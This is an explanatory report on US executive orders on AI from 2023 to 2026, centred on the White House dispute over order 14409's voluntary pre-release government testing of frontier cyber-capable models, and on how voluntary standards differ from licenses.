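# Executive Orders, State Preemption and Advisory Councils in US AI Policy

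## What an executive order can do, and who writes it

Executive orders are the main instrument of US federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI). An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, binding on them within the powers that the Constitution and statutes give the president. Because Congress has passed no general law on AI, Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have used orders since 2023 to decide which AI systems agencies buy and test, what companies must tell the government, how fast data centers get permits and, more recently, how the federal government treats states that regulate AI themselves. Presidents also take advice from outside councils, chiefly the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). Two disputes depend on what an order can legally do. Officials disagree about how much presidents should use orders to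 ask of the companies that build the most capable models, and states contest how far any order can apply to them.

### Orders, statutes, regulations and plans

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service introduction for Congress, explains that the power is nonetheless widely accepted as part of the office. In one of the first orders, George Washington asked the heads of departments for "a clear account" of their affairs. Many later orders are just as routine, but Franklin Roosevelt used one to intern Japanese Americans, and Harry Truman used one to end racial discrimination in the armed forces.

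A statute must pass both houses of Congress and then get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. It can bind anyone, and only a later statute can repeal it. Regulations rank below statutes. An agency writes them under powers that a statute gives it, usually after publishing a draft and taking public comments, and they can bind companies directly. To repeal a regulation, the agency normally has to repeat that procedure.

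An executive order needs no vote or public comment, but its reach is narrower. A 1957 House committee study, which Richards cites, found that orders generally govern officials and agencies and "usually affect private individuals only indirectly."

Presidential memoranda are harder to tell apart from executive orders because the two hardly differ in law. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2000 that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance, whatever its label. Orders are generally published in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, but a memorandum appears there only if the president decides that it has "general applicability and legal effect." A list of executive orders will leave out one of the more important AI directives of 2026, the national security memorandum NSPM-11. Trump signed it on June 5 to speed the adoption of AI across the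 military and the intelligence agencies. It also rescinded an earlier memorandum, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub*.

A White House plan sets out what an administration intends to do. It has no legal force of its own, so it changes nothing until officials follow it up with orders, rules, contracts or budgets.

### Where the force comes from

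An executive order is binding only if Article II of the Constitution or a statute gives the president the power to issue it. Few orders on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone.

The leading case dates from the Korean War. In 1952 Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills and so keep them running through a threatened strike. The steel companies sued and won. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Supreme Court that no statute and no clause of the Constitution authorized the seizure, and that Congress had considered and rejected this very method of settling labor disputes in 1947. Lawyers now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, who had himself been legal adviser to a president. Jackson sorted presidential acts into three categories:

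1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. Power is then at its greatest, because the president has the powers of the office plus everything that Congress can delegate. Courts presume that such acts are valid.
2. Congress has neither granted the power nor denied it. The president can rely only on the independent powers of the office, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight." Long silence from Congress may help, but the outcome tends to depend on events more than on theory.
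3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Power is at its "lowest ebb," and the act survives only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Truman's seizure fell into the third category because Congress had provided other ways to take over property and Truman had used none of them. Jackson conceded that the scheme was somewhat over-simplified, and in 1981 the Court described it as a spectrum.

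Three later cases from Richards's account bear on AI. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down a Trump order that cut off grants to cities refusing to help with immigration enforcement. The judges reasoned that Congress controls spending and had not let the president add that condition. The same year the Supreme Court upheld Trump's limits on entry from certain countries, because the immigration statute gave the president very broad discretion and courts traditionally defer to presidents in that field. Courts may defer less when the subject is purely domestic. In 1996 another appeals court struck down President Clinton's ban on federal contracts with employers who permanently replaced strikers.

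AI can fall on both sides of that line. The same model can be a consumer product and a tool for attacking foreign networks, and a court would probably give the president more latitude in the second case. But without an AI statute, a president who wants to command a private developer has to rely on an older law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

People who challenge an executive order usually sue the officials who carry it out rather than the president, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to sue over federal decisions.

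### From draft to signature

President Kennedy set the formal procedure in Executive Order 11030 in 1962, and later presidents have kept it with small changes. The process begins with a sponsor. Richards draws on interviews with former officials by the legal scholar Tara Leigh Grove, who found two usual routes: the president asks an official for a draft, or an agency wants a government-wide policy but lacks the authority to bind other agencies.

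The draft then goes to the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), with an explanation of its purpose and its relation to existing law. OMB sends it to other agencies with a stake in it, and most disputes over wording happen at this stage. The draft commonly goes through at least three versions and three rounds of comments, and presidents seldom take part personally.

Next the Office of Legal Counsel checks form and legality on behalf of the attorney general. The White House staff secretary confirms that the relevant offices around the president support the draft, then sends him the text with the legal certification and a memo on any remaining disagreements. Under Kennedy's procedure, a draft can still go to the president if OMB or the attorney general objects, as long as the reasons for the objection are included.

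A White House that skips these steps faces no penalty, so an official who is losing in the comment rounds has a reason to bypass them. Richards cites a *New York Times* report that Trump signed the first travel ban of 2017 with "little or no legal review," and Grove suggests that administrations depart from the routine when a subject is politically sensitive or they fear leaks.

After the president signs an order, it gets a number and is published in the Federal Register. Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, on AI and cybersecurity, was published there three days later as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A typical order gives particular officials 60, 90 or 180 days to produce a report, a rule or guidance, and much of the substance appears only in those documents. The officials answer to the president for meeting these deadlines. Orders routinely end with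 a disclaimer that they create no rights that outsiders can enforce in court.

They also end with a clause preserving the authority the law already gives each agency, as in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of order 14409. A president can tell an agency how to use its powers but cannot give it new ones. This limit applies even to terminology. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. But the order leaves the definition of AI in federal statute unchanged, Greenberg Traurig notes, and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose changes that only Congress can make.

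### Order 14110 and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023. Most of the long order assigned tasks to agencies: setting testing standards, writing guidance on the government's own use of AI, hiring, and conducting studies. Biden needed authority from a statute for the one part that applied to private companies.

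The statute was the Defense Production Act, which also dates from the Korean War. Richards describes its best-known power, which lets the president prioritize defense contracts and allocate materials. Trump used it in April 2020 to keep meat plants running during the pandemic. Biden relied instead on the Act's authority to gather information from industry. His order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to disclose their training plans, the results of safety tests, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and how those weights were protected. Until Commerce set a different threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had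 to report.

By invoking the Act, Biden claimed that his order belonged in Jackson's first category. Defenders could say that the Act exists so that the government knows what industries important to defense can do, and that advanced AI is plainly one of them. Critics answered that Congress wrote the Act to get goods produced, not to supervise software for the general public. Biden's legal position was stronger than Truman's, because he could at least point to a statute and a duty to report is a much lighter burden than the loss of a steel mill. But no court ruled on the question. The order required companies to report their test results but did not let the government stop the release of a model that had done badly.

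In September 2024, Commerce proposed a regulation to put the reporting on a regular schedule. It had not finalized the regulation when Trump took office on January 20, 2025. That day, he revoked order 14110 through order 14148, which rescinded dozens of Biden's directives. He needed no vote or public comments to do this. If a statute had imposed the reporting duty, he would have needed Congress to repeal it.

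Such reversals are common. Richards traces a 1992 order on notices to workers about union membership through four presidents: George H. W. Bush issued it, Clinton revoked it, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order, and Obama revoked George W. Bush's. Orders do not lapse when a president leaves office, however. In 2008, a counselor to George W. Bush said future presidents would "have to repeal or live with" an order on budget earmarks, according to a Congressional Research Service paper on the limits of orders. The paper also cites Obama's order to close the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay, which stayed open.

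Congress can make an order last by writing it into law, as it did with sanctions on Russia. It can also refuse to fund an order, or cancel one that rests on power it delegated to the president. It seldom cancels or changes orders, and a study that Richards cites found that it had modified fewer than 4% of them.

### Order 14179 and the AI Action Plan

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed order 14179, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set American dominance in AI as the policy, told advisers to find and undo agency actions taken under Biden's order, and gave them 180 days to write an action plan. Trump later wrote in the December order on state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that he "revoked my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry"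 under order 14179, but order 14148 had already revoked Biden's order.

Undoing the order's effects took longer than revoking it. OMB did not replace its guidance on federal use of AI until April 2025. The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up under Biden to test models, survived and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

The AI Action Plan came out in July 2025. The government's website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists its three pillars as faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sums up the plan as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations." On July 23, Trump gave parts of the plan legal force with three orders, on data center permits, AI exports and "woke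 AI." The last order tells agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It binds companies only as sellers to the government, but this still gives the government real influence over any company that wants federal contracts.

### The offices around the text

Six bodies recur in the making of these orders:

- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and coordinates agencies' work on it. Its director, Michael Kratsios, is the president's science adviser.
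- The National Cyber Director, a White House post that Congress created in 2021, advises on cybersecurity and coordinates the government's defenses.
- The Treasury Department looks after the financial system, including its exposure to cyberattacks.
- The Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and houses CAISI, which tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By November 2026 the center's name had changed to CAISSI.
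- The National Economic Council coordinates economic policy from inside the White House.
- PCAST, whose members come mostly from outside government, gives advice and commands nobody.

Of the six, only Treasury and Commerce can write regulations that bind companies. The others have influence through their access to the president and to the draft order.

### AI orders, October 2023 to December 2026

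Lists of AI orders differ slightly in which orders they include. The White House's list includes a general April 2025 order on federal procurement, which the table omits. Greenberg Traurig's tracker, which has entries as late as October 22, 2026, shows no AI order after the September 29 one. The September order's number comes from *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026).

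| Date | Order | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 30, 2023 | 14110 (Biden) | Reports from developers of the largest models; tasks for agencies. Ended Jan 20, 2025 |
| Jan 14, 2025 | 14141 (Biden) | AI infrastructure, including data centers on federal land. Ended Jul 23, 2025 |
| Jan 20, 2025 | 14148 (Trump, as are all below) | Revocation of 14110 and many other orders |
| Jan 23, 2025 | 14177 | New PCAST |
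| Jan 23, 2025 | 14179 | Review of actions under 14110; action plan within 180 days |
| Apr 23, 2025 | 14277 | Task force on AI education |
| Jul 23, 2025 | 14318 | Faster permits for data centers |
| Jul 23, 2025 | 14319 | "Ideological neutrality" in AI that agencies buy |
| Jul 23, 2025 | 14320 | Promotion of AI exports |
| Sep 30, 2025 | 14355 | AI in research on childhood cancer |
| Nov 24, 2025 | 14363 | Genesis Mission, an Energy Department platform for AI in science |
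| Dec 11, 2025 | 14365 | Action against state AI laws |
| Jun 2, 2026 | 14409 | Cyber defense; voluntary security frameworks for frontier models |
| Sep 29, 2026 | 14434 | "Super Intelligence" as the official term for AI |

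## The dispute among officials over testing AI before release

Trump called off the signing of Executive Order 14409 a few hours before the ceremony on May 21, 2026, and signed a lightly edited version twelve days later. His officials were arguing about pre-release access, the government's use or testing of a model before its developer releases it to others. Innovation-first officials saw delay and regulation as the main danger, while safety-first officials worried more about untested models. Most of what reporters learned about who took which side came from anonymous sources, including some White House officials with a stake in the dispute.

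### A model that Anthropic held back

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their code before attackers had equally good tools.

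White House officials had known about Mythos since February and by April feared for critical infrastructure, one official told Politico (cited in The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response, according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that his worry about what Mythos could do to the financial sector also reached Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who had seldom dealt with AI policy day to day.

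The disagreement became public in May. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying whether future models should go through a process "just like an FDA drug." The Food and Drug Administration has to approve a drug before anyone can sell it, so the comparison implied that models would need a license. Wiles answered on social media that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers." Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy to approve AI. In the same weeks CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, announced new agreements to test frontier models, but its staff had to take the web page down within days. *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed source as saying that the staff got no explanation.

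Officials were also fighting over who would do the testing. Commerce wanted to keep the job at CAISI, and the intelligence agencies wanted it for themselves, according to a *Washington Post* report that Kahn summarizes. Some people in industry sided with the intelligence agencies. By May 19, the White House was telling companies that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the defense of military networks, would decide which models the order covered. The draft deferred the question of what would happen if the tests showed a model to be dangerous, according to people familiar with it cited in *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

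### May 21

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the signing of an AI executive order the next afternoon. It canceled the event about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on planes, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Trump explained to reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it," that the United States was leading China, and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He also called the order a possible "blocker," according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*.

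The rest of this account relies mostly on unnamed sources and centers on David Sacks, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until late March and was co-chairing PCAST by May. Three officials had briefed him on the draft order: Michael Kratsios, the science adviser; Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director; and Will Scharf, the staff secretary. Sacks had signaled that he could accept it, according to the *Washington Post* account in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. He began to object on Wednesday night. On Thursday morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it," a senior White House official told Politico (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*).

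The staff secretary's check is usually the last step in clearing an order, so Sacks objected after officials would normally have settled their differences. The procedure does not prevent a president from hearing objections that late.

Reporters and some of the participants disagree about the timing of two other calls. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, both spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The *Washington Post* credited them, along with Sacks, with persuading him not to sign. Musk called this false and wrote that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign." Meta said that Zuckerberg, too, had talked to the president only afterwards. Both replies appear in *Who killed Trump's AI order*, an Agence France-Presse story in The Standard.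 Nobody has published phone records that could settle the matter. The evidence for Sacks's call is better because several news organizations reported it from their own sources and White House officials described its content in some detail.

Four people familiar with the planning also told Cai and colleagues that several chief executives could not come at such short notice, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were going to send more junior people. That may have made it easier to cancel the event, but it cannot be the whole reason. A scheduling problem would have required only a new date, and Trump eventually signed a new text with a shorter review window.

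### Twelve days later

According to unnamed aides in WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, Wiles took charge of reviving the order, with support from Bessent and Cairncross and opposition from Sacks. Wiles's side still had to persuade Trump. "Resolving the infighting only matters if it gets Trump to yes," one official said. Sacks continued to argue his case in public, writing on X that unnecessary regulation was the biggest threat to American innovation.

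Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that their models would only get more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday, June 1, with Wiles and Bessent in the room and Sacks on the phone. Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window and approved the order that night. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed the order that day without a ceremony. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* attributes this account to unnamed officials and other people familiar with the talks.

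### What changed in the text

The May draft leaked after the cancellation, and Gizmodo published it in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, so anyone can compare the draft with the signed text in the Federal Register without relying on unnamed sources.

| Provision | May draft | Signed June 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access to a covered frontier model | Up to 90 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners" | Up to 30 days before the same point |
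| Commerce Department's place in the consultation | Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST |
| Who decides which models the order covers | Director of the NSA, after consulting others | Same |
| Participation by companies | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing | Section 3(c): nothing in the section authorizes it | Same words |

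A covered frontier model is one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified benchmarking process. Apart from the two changes in the table, the texts differ only in minor wording, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government."

The change to Commerce's role is smaller than it looks, because the department already had a voice through NIST, its standards agency, which houses CAISI. The new wording gave that voice to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Two people told WIRED that he had taken little part in the drafting, partly because CAISI already gave him early access to new models.

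The shorter window was a real concession, but industry officials had asked for 14 days, according to three of Cai and colleagues' sources. Both texts count the window back from a model's release to trusted partners, the outside organizations that get it early so that they can strengthen their defenses. Many news reports suggest that the window ends later, and WIRED described it as the 30 days before public release. If a company planned to give a model to partners on September 1 and to the public on December 1, the government could have it from August 2 under the signed order, compared with June 3 under the May draft.

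Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cited a source who credited Sacks with the shorter window, the voluntary framework and the limit to advanced models. It also reported that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, pushed for the language against licensing. But the May draft already contained all of these except the shorter window, so Sacks cannot have gained the others by stopping the signing, though he may have won them in earlier rounds. In a similar assessment for the lobbying firm BGR, Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, said Sacks perhaps won the battle by delaying the order but "lost the war," because Trump then signed practically the same document.

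### Who wanted what

Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials at the National Economic Council and members of Vance's staff were receptive to the campaign against the order. The largest AI companies were not united against it. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support for the voluntary system before May 21, and on June 2 Anthropic publicly called the signed order "an important step."

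| Person or group | Reported position | What the report rests on |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Against government approval before release | His own public remarks; unnamed officials for the call to Trump |
| Ryan Baasch and others at the National Economic Council | Against licensing; receptive to the opponents | Unnamed sources |
| Some of the vice president's staff | Receptive to the opponents | Unnamed sources |
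| Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg | Against the May draft | Unnamed sources; Musk and Meta dispute the account |
| Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent, Sean Cairncross | For a voluntary framework | Unnamed aides |
| OpenAI | For the order in outline | Its lobbyist Chris Lehane on working with government; unnamed sources on the order itself |
| Anthropic | For the order | News reports in May; its own statement on June 2 |
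| Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies | For mandatory tests and government approval | Their signed letter |

Bannon, a former Trump strategist and popular right-wing podcast host, wanted far more than any version of the order contained. He signed a letter, organized by the conservative group Humans First, that compared advanced AI with nuclear systems and aviation and called for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of dangerous models before deployment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the letter on May 18. It also drew support from outside Trump's base. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* noted that the signers included people from established AI safety organizations, among them Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute.

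In a poll of Republican voters that the same institute published on May 22, 79% favored government tests before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. An advocacy group's poll on its own cause deserves some caution, but even a much smaller majority would put Sacks at odds with many of the president's voters. Without an AI statute, Trump could not have given the signers everything they wanted through an executive order.

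### The argument against a review window

According to officials, Sacks argued to Trump that the American lead over China in AI is decisive, that a government review would use up some of it, and that a voluntary review would eventually become compulsory. He also argued that companies were already cooperating.

Trump's explanation relied on the US lead over China. Supporters of testing mostly accept that the lead matters, but they can object that it matters for defense as well. In May, Sacks himself told Fox Business that Chinese models would have advanced cyber capabilities within "six months or so" and that the country needed to "harden our systems" now. If so, some of that lead time is best used to fix vulnerable systems.

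On June 2 Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. If Chinese developers were that far behind, a 90-day testing window would equal between a quarter and a half of the American lead, and a 30-day window between a twelfth and a sixth. Even these fractions overstate the loss, because a developer can train its next model while officials test the current one. Sacks argues that release is what counts. "As long as we keep releasing, we will stay ahead," he wrote in July, in a post quoted by WIRED. But he also argued in the same post that the American lead was even larger if one counted the models still inside the labs, and a month's delay matters less to a country with a comfortable lead.

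Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors who favored the order, concede that the testing window delays release for companies that take part. Several executives told WIRED that they might not be ready to share models 90 days before release. Speaking to Axios, an industry source asked whether the long window would stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

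How much a pre-release review delays a model depends on when the company would otherwise have released it. On his podcast, Sacks dismissed pre-release approval as "solving a problem that didn't really exist," since Anthropic and others were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. If so, officials could test such a model during the months the company was holding it back, and the review would add little delay. Sacks's argument that reviews are unnecessary therefore weakens his objection that they cause delay, which is strongest for models that companies would otherwise release at once.

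The government's capacity sets another limit. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed to a recent period in which companies released six models in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein repeat the example and doubt that CAISI has the resources for a queue like that. Six releases in three months is two a month. If companies submit every model and the government uses the full window, the number under review at any one time is the monthly rate multiplied by the length of the window in months:

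- 90 days: 2 × 3 = 6 models
- 30 days: 2 × 1 = 2 models
- 14 days: 2 × 0.47 = 0.9, or about one model

Six is probably too high for the order as written, because many new models would fall below the cyber threshold. But rivals often release models close together, so the peak could be well above the average.

Suppose the government has enough experts to review two models at a time. With 30-day reviews, they can finish 24 models a year, which is how many arrive. With 90-day reviews, they can finish only eight, leaving 16. A voluntary system would let companies release those 16 on schedule but untested, leaving a gap in security, while a compulsory system would delay them and slow the industry. If each model needs a fixed number of tests, a shorter window gives the testers less time without reducing their work.

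Sacks worried that the voluntary review would become a de facto license, meaning a step that companies could not in practice refuse, and that a later administration would make it legally compulsory. The drafters anticipated this complaint and included section 3(c), which rules out reading the order as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. But the clause excludes little that an executive order could have done anyway, and it does not bind Congress or a future president.

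Some evidence supports Sacks here. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the review was not mandatory but that the White House had "an agreement from all of them" to abide by it. A company might find it hard to be the only one to back out. The government would also help choose the trusted partners, which gives officials some influence over who gets a new model first. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticized the signed order for its "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that such programs could spread from security to content. Frazier and Rozenshtein admit that a voluntary program can become a template for a compulsory one, but they judge the risk worth taking. Stopping the order would not have removed the risk, because officials who want to pressure a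 company can use other laws. In June, about a week after the signing, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic that Axios described as effectively a licensing regime.

### The argument for one

Supporters of testing argue that new models can find dangerous flaws in software, and that defenders need time to fix those flaws before attackers have the same models. They also argue that a government without a settled process will improvise one badly.

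Few people in this dispute deny that the models can find dangerous flaws. Sacks called the concerns about Mythos legitimate. By late May Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model itself rated as high or critical. Anthropic and six outside security firms then checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real, according to Techzine and Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*. These numbers come from the company that sells the model, which is a reason for caution, although the outside firms' involvement makes them more credible. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, but Mythos also built an attack on wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The attack would let someone run a fake bank website that a customer could not tell from the real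 one.

The head start is harder to defend in the form the order gives it, because finding flaws is now much faster than fixing them. When Techzine wrote, software maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Fixes still lagged five months later. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws of all severities by November 2 and knew of fixes for 629 (12%).

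These figures make 14 days look very short. Even if someone found and confirmed a flaw on the first day, the window would close at about the time an average repair was finished. The figures also support the original 90 days, which is roughly how long security researchers usually keep a new flaw private. An opponent can use the same figures to argue that, if too few skilled people are available to check and repair code, giving the government early access does not supply more of them.

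The window gives the government up to 30 days with the model before trusted partners get it. The operators of hospitals, banks and power companies could therefore lose up to a month of defensive work while officials run their tests. Supporters can reply that the government needs to protect its own networks and to know what a model can do before it helps choose who gets it next, which is a good argument for a short period of exclusive access. The partners get their head start later, between their release and the public release, and the order sets no length for that gap.

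Frazier and Rozenshtein are most concerned about the danger of having no process. They expect a serious AI-enabled attack eventually, and they think a White House without rules would improvise a response under pressure. They quote Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who describes the situation without a process as "opaque and essentially lawless," with the government getting access through back channels on terms that vary from case to case.

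Events in the spring bear them out. According to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies but looked less closely at OpenAI's plans to widen access to GPT-5.5. Tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos. Neither company could cite a rule that explained the different treatment.

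It is less clear that an order like this one solves the problem. The export controls on Anthropic came after the signing. Supporters can fairly answer that the agencies had 60 days to design the testing framework and that Lutnick acted long before the deadline. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished the framework in August and still had not published it in September. A process with secret terms gives outsiders little of the predictability that Frazier and Rozenshtein wanted. Others wanted a stronger order, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who said that this one was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans."

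### Where the labels fail

"Innovation-first" describes Sacks's position on licensing but not his call to strengthen American systems immediately, which is what most of the order is about. The National Economic Council does not fit a single label either, since its director, Hassett, suggested the comparison with drug approval while his deputy worked to rule out licenses. Wiles rebuked Hassett for that comparison and three weeks later helped revive the testing order. She may have consistently opposed government approval and favored an early look, a position that neither label covers.

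Politico's sources described three camps, with Sacks in one, Wiles and Bessent in the middle, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his undersecretary Emil Michael in the most cautious. The Pentagon fits this description worst, because it wanted more government control over companies and fewer limits on the government. One official said Hegseth thought the order did not go far enough, but the sources said his camp feared that China or other rivals would exploit the technology, which is different from believing that companies should hold back untested models. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose," including autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. WIRED's sources gave the Pentagon only a minor role in writing the order and said Michael mainly wanted early access to the models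 for his own department.

Companies are divided along similar lines. Some industry officials wanted a shorter review window but also wanted intelligence agencies to run the reviews, which few people would consider light oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the order, even though they build some of the most capable models and would have had the most to submit.

Alliances also shifted from issue to issue. Bessent and Cairncross worked together to revive the order in May. By mid-June, according to Axios's unnamed sources, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, and Bessent thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. In the summer, a senior White House official told WIRED that the debate over Chinese models was "an argument with ten sides." By then, Lutnick had restricted Anthropic's exports, though he took a more relaxed view of Chinese competition than Bessent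 did. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration was still debating a new AI regulatory body in September, and that Sacks opposed it.

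## Voluntary testing and licensing

The order that came out of this dispute made government testing voluntary. Within six weeks of the signing, Anthropic had withdrawn two models on the government's orders, and OpenAI had held back the general release of a family of models at the government's request. Neither company was following the order's procedure, because officials had not finished designing it.

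### The procedure in order 14409

Much of the order is about defending existing computer systems. Trump gave officials 30 days to prioritize the defense of military, intelligence and civilian government networks. He also told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

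The Treasury had until July 2 to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with any AI companies and infrastructure operators that wanted to join. Without one, three companies might scan the same library and send its few maintainers three reports of the same flaw. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the repairs. Anthropic's figures suggested a shortage of people to fix flaws, which a clearinghouse addresses more directly than a testing window does. But the only provision on grants in the White House's published text of the order has the budget office look for money for tools that detect flaws, which would lengthen the queue for repairs.

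Section 3 covers new models. Officials had 60 days, until August 1, to work out the details. A company that takes part would go through these steps:

1. The company asks whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model. To answer, officials use classified tests of cyber capabilities, designed by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The director of the NSA has the final word on the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the head of CISA.
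2. If the model is covered, the company gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply to the officials who use it.
3. The company and the government choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.
4. The company releases the model to those partners and later, if it wants, to the public.

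No official has to approve the release, and the order sets no penalty for a bad test result. It also does not require the government to finish testing within the 30 days or to explain its findings. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate."

A company could in principle skip the testing and licensing. But the tests are classified, so it has to ask to find out whether its model is covered, according to the hightechir newsletter's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

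Section 3(c), the clause on mandatory licensing, does not stop an agency from demanding a license under another law. The Commerce Department demanded such a license ten days after the signing.

### Telling a standard from a license

A license, like the FDA approval that Hassett mentioned, is legal permission, and a company that goes ahead without it breaks the law. A voluntary standard, such as NIST's guidance on managing AI risks, is at the other extreme, because a developer can ignore it without penalty from the government.

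A company that refuses a condition of doing business loses a particular customer or benefit. A developer that will not meet the requirements of the "woke AI" order loses federal sales but can still sell to everyone else. A de facto license is also formally voluntary, but the consequences of refusing would be so severe that the company has no realistic choice.

| | Cost of refusing | Who can say no to a release | Are the criteria public? | Can the company appeal? |
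|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | No government penalty | Only the company | Usually | It has nothing to appeal |
| Condition of doing business | A lost contract or benefit | Nobody, though the buyer can refuse to buy | Usually, in a rule or contract | Often |
| De facto license | More than the company can bear | Officials, through pressure | Often not | Rarely, because officials have made no formal decision |
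| License | Breaking the law | An official with legal power | Normally | Normally, to the agency or a court |

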